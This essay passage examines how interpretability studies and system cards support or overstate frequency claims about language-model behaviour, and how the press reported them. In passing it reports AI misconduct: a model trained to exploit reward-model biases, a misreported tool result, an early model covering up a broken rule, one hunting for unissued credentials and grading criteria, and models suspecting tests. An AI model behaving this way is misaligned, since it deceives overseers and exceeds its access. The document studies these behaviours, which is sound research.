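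Lindsey and colleagues call the generality they find "only a lower bound", because different features may do the same job on different prompts. That is right for features that fail to match, but counting matches can also overstate generality, since two prompts may share an active feature that matters on only one of them.

### Refusals on 200 harmful prompts

The refusal study began with a request for the bleach and ammonia advertisement, which Haiku declines to write. Lindsey and colleagues then drew graphs for 200 harmful requests from the public dataset Sorry Bench and ranked features by average influence across the graphs. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and they were also strongly connected to one another in the CLT's fixed weights.

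Influence is better evidence than activity that the model used a feature, because it estimates how much the feature contributed to the answer. But a feature that contributed a little to every refusal can have the same average influence as one that contributed a lot to a few. The researchers could turn the ranking into a rate by reporting the share of refusals on which each feature's influence passes some threshold.

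Harmless prompts would be a useful comparison. For the bleach request, the researchers traced the refusal back from the word "I", because Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I apologize". If they did the same for the other requests, some of the influential features may simply make the model start a reply with "I". Those features would also rank highly on harmless questions that Haiku answers in the first person.

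### A feature that is active in every conversation

The clearest count in the paper concerns the model with a hidden goal. Other researchers had trained this model to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score its answers. The training included invented accounts of these biases, in which reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to poems followed by a verse about the task.

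In ordinary text, the feature that Lindsey and colleagues counted was active almost only on mentions of these biases or of the invented study behind them. In the conversation layout, it was active on all 100 short prompts. Without the layout, it was active on only one of the same 100, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which touches on one of the biases. The wording was identical in both conditions, so only the layout can explain the difference. If the prompts were a random sample of short requests, the 95% intervals for how often the feature is active would be 96% to 100% with the layout and about 0% to 5% without it.

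Five other features that seemed related to the biases varied more. They were active on 100%, 19%, 68%, 92% and 100% of the conversations and on at most 3% of the plain prompts, so the rate for "bias features" depends on the feature.

Lindsey and colleagues write that the model is "thinking" about the biases all the time when it acts as the assistant. The count supports this for short prompts if thinking means having the feature active. How much the features affect the answer is a separate question, and the researchers examined it in only three conversations:

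- **A one-line poem.** Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of an added verse about the task from about 48% to 12%.
- **A question about law schools.** The researchers let the model continue 50 times from the end of its list. It told the user to call 911 about crimes in 42% of continuations and to vote in 56%. With the bias features suppressed, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.
- **The best ingredient for soup.** The model answered "Chocolate", mostly through features that are active for recipes in general. The route through the bias features was weak, though suppressing them still changed the answer to "vegetables".

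The bias features were active in all three conversations but contributed much less to the third answer than to the others. Counting the conversations in which the features were active would not show this difference. To measure how often the model uses the circuit, researchers could suppress the bias features in a random sample of conversations and record how often the answer changes.

A model can represent a concept without using it to choose the next token. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) drew two graphs for each prompt in the open model Gemma-2-2B, the usual one tracing the next token and another tracing the score of a linear probe for a concept such as toxicity. Removing the features found only in the toxicity probe's graph cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next token. Removing the features found only in the next-token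 graph changed the token every time and left the score almost unchanged. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token on 25% of prompts. The features might affect later words, which this test doesn't cover.

Another claim in the Haiku paper could be tested by counting cases, as with the bias feature. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of him. In the graph, "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in conversations generally. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku activates the "can't answer" features by default in any conversation, and that recognising a famous name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. They base this claim about every conversation on a handful of prompts. Running Haiku on 100 random questions with unfamiliar names and 100 with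 famous ones would be an easy test.

### What a clean audit is worth

A safety audit looks for harmful mechanisms in a model, and for that purpose one example can be enough. If researchers find features that make a model hide its mistakes, and show that suppressing them stops the hiding, the developer has a reason to act before anyone knows whether the model does this in one conversation in ten or one in a million. The rate still matters for decisions such as whether to delay a release.

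An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues think it quite likely that their method would miss the computation that mattered. They write that in a formal argument that a model is safe, finding no problems would probably provide only "a very modest update against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous".

The reason is the low detection rate. Suppose that 10% of models contain a harmful mechanism, that an audit finds it a quarter of the time, and that the audit wrongly reports one in 1% of harmless models. By Bayes' theorem,

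$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{found}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.25}{0.1 \times 0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.74$$

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.75}{0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 0.08$$

Finding a mechanism raises the probability that the model is harmful from 10% to 74%, while finding none lowers it only to 8%. This asymmetry depends on false alarms being rare. If the audit falsely flagged 10% of harmless models, finding a mechanism would raise the probability only to 22%. An intervention therefore has to confirm the mechanism before it counts as such strong evidence.

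A clean result is even weaker evidence of absence when the mechanism is rare. If a mechanism operates on one prompt in 1,000 and the method detects it a quarter of the time, an audit of 1,000 random prompts has a 78% chance of missing it. Auditors can improve their odds by choosing prompts that look likely to trigger the mechanism. This selection would invalidate an estimate of prevalence, but it is sensible when the aim is to find one case.

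### Single transcripts in two system cards

Developers now use evidence from models' internals in system cards, the capability and safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes something close to a false alarm. In an automated test, a tool returned the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491, and the model told the user the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model meant to deceive.

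An attribution graph suggested a more innocent explanation. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and it attended back to that result when it reported the tool's answer. Features for deception were active just after it wrote the number, so Anthropic thinks the model then recognised its own report as misleading. On this account, the deception features responded to the false report without causing it. The test was one example of a wider pattern of misreported tool results, but the graph covers only this episode and doesn't show how many other cases have the same explanation.

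The selection is more obvious in another case from the same card. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The researchers examined five such transcripts with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, and the other language appeared in the descriptions long before the model switched to it. All five were chosen because they contained a switch, so they can't show how often the model guesses at a user's native language but keeps answering in English.

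Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search through transcripts from the model's training. For each feature representing a concept such as deception, the researchers flagged a transcript if the feature's peak activity would rank in the top 1% of a reference set. They then grouped the flagged transcripts, discarded uninteresting groups, and read the most worrying ones. In one episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched files for the criteria used to grade its work.

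The number of flags doesn't measure the rate of manipulation, because the cut-off will flag about 1% of transcripts for each feature if they resemble the reference set, however the model behaves. Anthropic presents the episodes as case studies and reports that it sometimes fixed training problems found this way. It was reasonable to act on individual cases, since they can show that a problem exists even though they can't show how common it is.

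The card also describes two transcripts in which early versions of the model broke a rule and covered it up. In one, the model accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up, then submitted that answer with a widened margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion were active as it chose the margin. Anthropic calls such cases rare and has not seen them in the final version. But it gives no rate for the internal signs of a cover-up, such as how often the same features are active when the model chooses an honest margin.

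Even with a rate, the activity of such features would be hard to interpret. In another episode, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Weakening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model less likely to search, but so did moderately strengthening it, because the model then refused the task more often. So the same feature may prompt a harmful action in one transcript and prevent it in another.

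Both cards do give rates for signs that a model suspects it is being tested.

| Model | Finding | Internal evidence | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Misreported tool result | One attribution graph | None |
| Opus 4.6 | Switch to another language | Descriptions of activity in five transcripts | None |
| Opus 4.6 | Suspicion of a test during training | Features monitored on a sample of transcripts | About 1 transcript in 1,000 |
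| Mythos Preview | Cover-up of a broken rule | Features and descriptions in two transcripts | None for the internal signs |
| Mythos Preview | Suspicion of a test during safety audits | Descriptions, plus what the model wrote | 7.6% of turns |
| Mythos Preview | Suspicion of a test during internal coding work | Descriptions of activity | 7 of about 2,700 turns |

For Mythos Preview, the researchers first removed audits that openly mentioned testing. At the start of each of the model's remaining turns, they applied an activation verbalizer, which is Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' term for the describing half of a natural language autoencoder. They then had the descriptions graded for signs of suspicion. The comparison with real coding work is a useful control because it suggests that the descriptions rarely show suspicion when there is little reason for it. Anthropic warns that false reports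 of suspicion could be more common in higher-stakes conversations.

The audit rate of unspoken suspicion depends on the unit counted. Suspicion appeared in 7.6% of turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Of the conversations, 71.3% showed none, so at most 28.7% showed some. Most full audits, which can contain several conversations, showed some. These figures are compatible because longer text has more places where a sign could appear. At a rate of 7.6% per turn, four independent turns would include at least one sign 27% of the time.

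The tool's errors also affect the rates. A probe for the same suspicion agreed only weakly with the descriptions. The examples Anthropic prints are transcripts that both methods flagged, so they are clearer than a typical case behind the 7.6%.

### Counting with automatic annotation

Counting steps in attribution graphs by hand would require annotating hundreds of graphs, at one to two hours each. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, instead. The model describes each feature from five passages that activate it, sorts the descriptions into groups, and merges or drops groups in a final pass. Annotating a heavily pruned graph of Gemma-2-2B this way costs about five cents.

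The groups are at least coherent. For 15 graphs that people had also annotated, the researchers gave a language model a description of each group and asked it to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 67% of the time for groups made by people and between 81% and 93% of the time for automatic ones. But a coherent group may not correspond to a step in the studied model's computation, and on arithmetic problems the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the known steps.

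Patel and colleagues then applied the method to 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the unmentioned step and half with a country. The annotator found a group for that step in 97 graphs. They checked the other three by hand. Two contained relevant features that the annotator had left out, and one contained none. The annotator therefore found the step in 97 of the 99 graphs that had it, a detection rate of 98%. This rate applies only to the last stage of the method, since it doesn't account for features that pruning removed or that the transcoders never captured.

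False positives are harder to judge. The annotator sees the question and the model's three most likely next tokens, so it might label a loose collection of features "Texas" because the question calls for Texas. Showing it the same question with features from a different question's graph would show how often it does this. Interventions provide some reassurance, since suppressing the feature groups made the right answer less likely and doubling their activity made it more likely.

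The 97% is how often the middle step appeared in the graph, not how often Gemma reasons successfully in two steps, because the groups also appeared on questions that the model got wrong. When Birardi and Paulo swapped only the state features in the same model, the answer changed to the new capital for just 24% of pairs of states.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, object to relying on descriptions written by language models, because earlier work found that such descriptions can fail to predict the effects of interventions. They instead edit a fact in the model, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and see which features in the graph change. They did this for 500 facts in Gemma-2-2B.

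Friedman and Song's results show that even a large automatic count can depend on one choice of threshold. After an edit, 94.4% of the features in the new graph counted as having appeared. When they required a feature to change more than almost all features did on control prompts about other subjects, the share fell to 14.0%. They also released a tool that pools a feature's score over several wordings of the same fact, which could help separate stable features from those that depend on a particular wording, but they haven't evaluated it.

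A feature that recurs often may still have little to do with the concept being studied. Palit and colleagues looked for features that recur across the graphs of 100 prompts. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of them, but it was almost equally active on positive and negative sentences. It probably detects film reviews. A feature for reasoning appeared in the graphs of 71 prompts that needed several steps and in none that needed only recall. But it responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it may reflect how the questions were worded.

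The features that best predicted the probes' scores appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues see this as a stable core beneath graphs that otherwise differ from prompt to prompt. The ratio is hard to interpret without the base rate. If a random feature appeared in 2% of graphs, the core features would appear in 12% to 42%, so each would be missing from most graphs. Some enrichment is also expected, because a feature that almost never appears can't predict much.

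### From 1,000 graphs to two examples

Patel and colleagues also tried an open-ended search. They annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, after filtering out those whose next word was easy to predict or uninformative. A second language model rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers read the top 10 and found two interesting.

One example came from the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text doesn't mention water, and a longer sample from the model read "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for a river, so the features might be active simply because they help predict "Fork". Suppressing them and checking whether the later words change would help to tell which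 explanation is right. In the other example, about an Academy Award, the graph contained a separate group for each of several likely categories.

The search can't tell us how common interesting mechanisms are, either as two in 10 or as two in 1,000, because the 10 graphs were the ones the rating model rated highest and nobody read the other 990. If the researchers had read a random 50 of those and found nothing interesting, the 95% upper bound would be about 6%, or up to 59 interesting graphs among the 990. The search is still more informative than an example published alone, because the team recorded how many graphs it started with and how it narrowed them down.

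Automation therefore produced a rate for the capitals questions and two more selected examples for Wikipedia. Both experiments used the same annotator, but for the capitals the researchers had decided in advance what to look for and checked every graph for it. They could do the same with Wikipedia by checking all 1,000 graphs, for instance, for a group that represents a word the model writes only later. Annotating them would cost about $50, at five cents each. Checking the annotator for errors would take most of the effort, since a researcher would need 100 to 200 hours to read even 100 random graphs by hand.

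## How the March 2025 findings were announced and reported

Anthropic announced the Haiku findings to general readers in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published the same day as the papers. VentureBeat, a technology news site, interviewed Joshua Batson, the Haiku paper's corresponding author. Batson also spoke to Fortune for Kahn's article *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (2025). Perrigo's report in TIME, *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, draws on an interview with Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder.

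All of these texts describe the planning finding, so it is the easiest one to follow from the paper to the news.

| Text | Subject of the planning claim | Frequency word | Limits mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Haiku | "Often" | Planned words found in about half of the poems, useful graphs for about a quarter of prompts, a biased sample of cases |
| Anthropic | Claude | None | The method sees a fraction of the computation, may add artifacts, and takes hours per short prompt |
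| Batson, quoted by VentureBeat | "This", apparently thinking ahead in general | "Probably", "all over the place" | The best evidence is one example |
| VentureBeat | "These models", then Claude | None | The method sees a fraction of the computation, and the analysis is laborious |
| Kahn | Claude | None, but only "certain kinds of tasks" | The method is approximate, leaves out attention, takes hours, and may not suit long prompts |
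| Perrigo | Claude, writing one couplet | None | The method sees a fraction of the computation and takes hours |

Neither the "about half" nor the one-quarter figure appears in the announcement or in any of the three news reports.

### What the announcement changed

In the announcement, Anthropic writes that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". In the same list, it writes that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a conceptual space shared between languages and "on occasion" makes up an argument to agree with the user. Since those two findings are qualified, readers could reasonably assume that the one about planning has no such limit, although "will" can also describe an occasional tendency, as in "cats will eat grass".

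The announcement's wording doesn't follow the evidence. The researchers had compared shared features across many translated paragraphs, and the announcement reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model. Yet it qualifies that finding with "sometimes" and uses no qualifier for planning, though the researchers had found signs of planning in only about half of the poems.

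The announcement also broadens the subject from one model to a family of models. It names Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model studied, but then mostly refers to "Claude". The phrase "many words ahead" somewhat overstates the distance, because "rabbit" is the seventh word of its line.

Anthropic also describes the studies as covering "simple tasks representative of ten crucial model behaviors", which could mislead readers about how the researchers chose their cases. The paper calls those cases a biased sample. Anthropic probably meant that each task is an example of one behaviour, but a reader could take "representative" to mean typical.

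The announcement also simplifies the Dallas example. It describes Haiku as combining facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response", although the paper reports a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one. VentureBeat's wording, "rather than merely regurgitating", is slightly more accurate because it allows for both routes.

Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that even on short, simple prompts the method "only captures a fraction of the total computation", and that some of what it shows may be an artifact. But these limits concern how much of Haiku's computation the researchers can see on one prompt, so a reader could accept all of them and still believe that Claude plans every rhyme it writes.

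### A guess in an interview

Batson made the broadest statement about planning when he told VentureBeat, "This is probably happening all over the place." He went on to say that even before the research he would have guessed that the model thinks ahead in various contexts, and that "this example" was the most compelling evidence so far "of that capability". Without that context, his first remark sounds like a prevalence claim that contradicts the paper.

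Batson presented the claim about frequency as a conjecture and the claim about one example as a finding. The paper makes the same distinction in its statement of scope. If someone later showed that Haiku plans only one rhyme in 20, Batson's conjecture would be wrong, but the account of the experiment would still be accurate. Presenting "Claude plans ahead" as a result would have been misleading whatever later experiments showed.

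VentureBeat places the quotation "this is probably happening all over the place" right after a paragraph on "the most striking discoveries", so a reader may mistake it for one of them.

### The news reports

Perrigo stays closest to the evidence on planning. The article opens with the carrot couplet and describes in the past tense what the researchers saw. Perrigo then asks how much further such models might be able to plan, which treats the extent of planning as unknown. Perrigo also uses the couplet against the view that language models are merely sophisticated autocomplete and never plan, a view that one good example is enough to challenge.

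Perrigo's article is less careful about the experiments. It reports that the model ended the line with "jaguar" when the researchers suppressed the rhyme feature, but "jaguar" was only the most common ending, with a probability of 35%. The article also describes the tool as showing the model's activity "in perfect HD", which is hard to reconcile with the later admission that the tool captures only a fraction of the computation.

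Kahn limits the planning claim to "certain kinds of tasks" and says that Claude "is capable of" lying about its reasoning to please a user. "Lying" is a strong word, but one example can support little more than a claim about what Claude "is capable of". Kahn also gives the fullest account of the method's limits, including its failure to explain attention. Yet Kahn introduces the findings as answers about how Claude, "and probably most other LLMs", work. Kahn hedges with "probably", but the paper studied Haiku and did not survey other companies' models. Later tests found that, unlike Haiku, several open models don't plan at the newline.

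The article also mixes up which kind of question leads Claude to make up a reasoning process. Kahn writes that this happens when Claude is asked "an easier question that the model can answer more or less instantly", then quotes Batson on a calculation that Claude claimed to have run. In the paper and the announcement, that calculation was for the cosine of a large number, which Haiku couldn't work out.

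Kahn's description fits a different example better. Haiku can add 36 and 59 without written steps, but when asked how, it describes carrying the one, which isn't the method the researchers traced. Kahn may have merged the two cases. The change matters because people probably ask chatbots far more easy questions than cosine problems, so if Claude invented calculations on easy questions, the problem would be much more common than the paper's example suggests.

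IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Claude "often picks rhyming words in advance", keeping the paper's own word "often". It also states that "no actual computation had taken place" when Claude worked from a user's hint, but the researchers did trace a computation in that case, which ran backwards from the hint. The phrase comes closer to describing the imaginary calculator example.

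The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI microscope reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry* says Claude chooses its rhymes first and then builds "each line" towards them. It adds that changing the target words produces "an entirely different poem", although the researchers changed only the second line of a couplet.

### Why writers drop the frequency

"Claude plans ahead" is close to what linguists call a generic, a general statement with no word such as "some" or "most" to show how widely it applies. Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues (2019) examined 1,149 psychology articles and found that 89% used generics to describe results, according to the summary quoted in *Recently in the sister blog* (2020). In the same project, 1,578 online workers and undergraduates judged findings more important when phrased as generics. Maureen Callanan, one of the researchers, told UC Santa Cruz (2019) that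 describing how five-year-olds behave is different from reporting how the children in one study behaved.

Researchers write this way even when they know the limits of their data. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* reports that more than 52% of articles made generalised claims despite stating limits on how far their results apply. The word "routinely" in the Haiku paper's introduction is a milder case of the same problem.

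People also accept generics on weak evidence. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, describe experiments by Cimpian and colleagues (2010) about invented creatures called lorches. People often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" as true when fewer than half of lorches had them. But people who were told only the generic sentence estimated that more than 90% of lorches had purple feathers.

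The experiments were about how many members of a group have a trait, not how often one model does something, so applying them to Claude is an extrapolation. But if readers treat claims about a model's behaviour in the same way, a writer who knows that about half of the poems showed planning could honestly write "Claude plans its rhymes", and readers could take it to mean that nearly all of them did.

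Experts and the public may also read the same generic differently. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate how broadly 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Psychologists rated generic conclusions 0.32 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points narrower. Experts from other fields didn't differ clearly from laypeople. An interpretability researcher may therefore read "Claude plans ahead" as shorthand for a result on certain prompts, without realising that the public takes it more broadly.

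### How much comes from the press release

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) investigated where exaggeration in science news starts. They collected 462 press releases on health research issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, the original papers, and 668 news stories. They counted a press release or story as exaggerated if its claims went further than the paper's.

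| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the press release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The last type is closest to the shift from one couplet to Claude in general, because it also extends a result beyond what the researchers studied. But none of the three types covers frequency claims directly. The study is also observational, and press officers and journalists may both be tempted to overstate the same findings.

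News coverage of the Haiku paper mostly followed the announcement. The announcement had qualified its claim about working backwards but not its claim about planning, and VentureBeat did the same, writing that the models "plan ahead when writing poetry" and "sometimes even work backward". All three news reports repeat the announcement's statement that the method is laborious and incomplete, but none gives the figures that appear only in the paper. The reporters didn't rely on the announcement alone, however. VentureBeat quotes the paper's description of its reasoning cases as "an example" and "two examples", and Kahn explains a problem with attention that the announcement doesn't mention.

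Exaggerating may not attract much more coverage. In the study by Sumner and colleagues, 59% of press releases with exaggerated advice led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of those without. The gap was also about seven percentage points for the other two types of exaggeration. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the data don't rule out a real advantage. Caveats were rare, but the researchers found no sign that they discouraged news coverage.

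Press offices can also change their habits. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that one type of exaggeration became less common after researchers had drawn attention to it.

### Summaries written by AI

Many people now ask chatbots to summarise papers, which adds another step where qualifications can be lost. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it used a generic statement, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

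Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. When asked simply to summarise them, Llama 3.3 70B produced 89 summaries with generalised conclusions, GPT-4o 65 and DeepSeek 46. Asking for accuracy raised the counts to 93, 80 and 87. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may reward confident, widely applicable answers because human raters prefer them. Summaries from the three Claude models they tested didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts.

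The researchers also compared AI summaries of 100 full articles with summaries of the same articles written by experts for a medical newsletter. They report that the AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations. That figure is an odds ratio (4.85), which is easy to misread. If 40% of the expert summaries had generalised, for example, this ratio would mean that about 76% of the AI summaries did, less than twice as many.

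The most frequent change was from a quantified statement to a generic one. Turning "planned word features in about half of the poems" into "Claude plans its rhymes" would be an example. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse.

Some of the changes may also matter less to readers than the counts suggest. Clelland and Haigh showed 101 adults different versions of real health headlines and found no significant difference between "X helps Y" and "X helped Y" in how important or widely applicable the finding seemed. Peters and colleagues found that people read past-tense claims more narrowly, but their sample included many experts, and psychologists and biomedical researchers reacted to the tense more strongly than laypeople did.

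### Rewriting the planning claim

The announcement's sentence could keep its scope without getting any longer:

> Claude 3.5 Haiku plans some of its rhymes before it starts the line.

This wording names the model and the task, and includes the word "some". Putting the original sentence in the past tense would probably not have been enough for lay readers. "Claude may plan its rhymes" would be wrong because it casts doubt on whether Haiku plans at all. There is good evidence that it does, but how often is uncertain.

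"Some" is still a weak signal. In the experiment by Clelland and Haigh, adding it to a headline lowered readers' average estimate of how many people would benefit only from 54% to 50%. They note that readers in the earlier work by DeJesus and colleagues responded more when a title contained several cues. A second and third sentence could supply them:

> We found signs of this in about half of the poems we examined, and our method may have missed others. In one couplet, suppressing the planned word changed both the ending and the words leading up to it.

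The second sentence gives the only available figure and a reason it could be too low. The third describes the experiment that supports the existence claim. The actual counts would be even better than "about half", but the paper doesn't give them.
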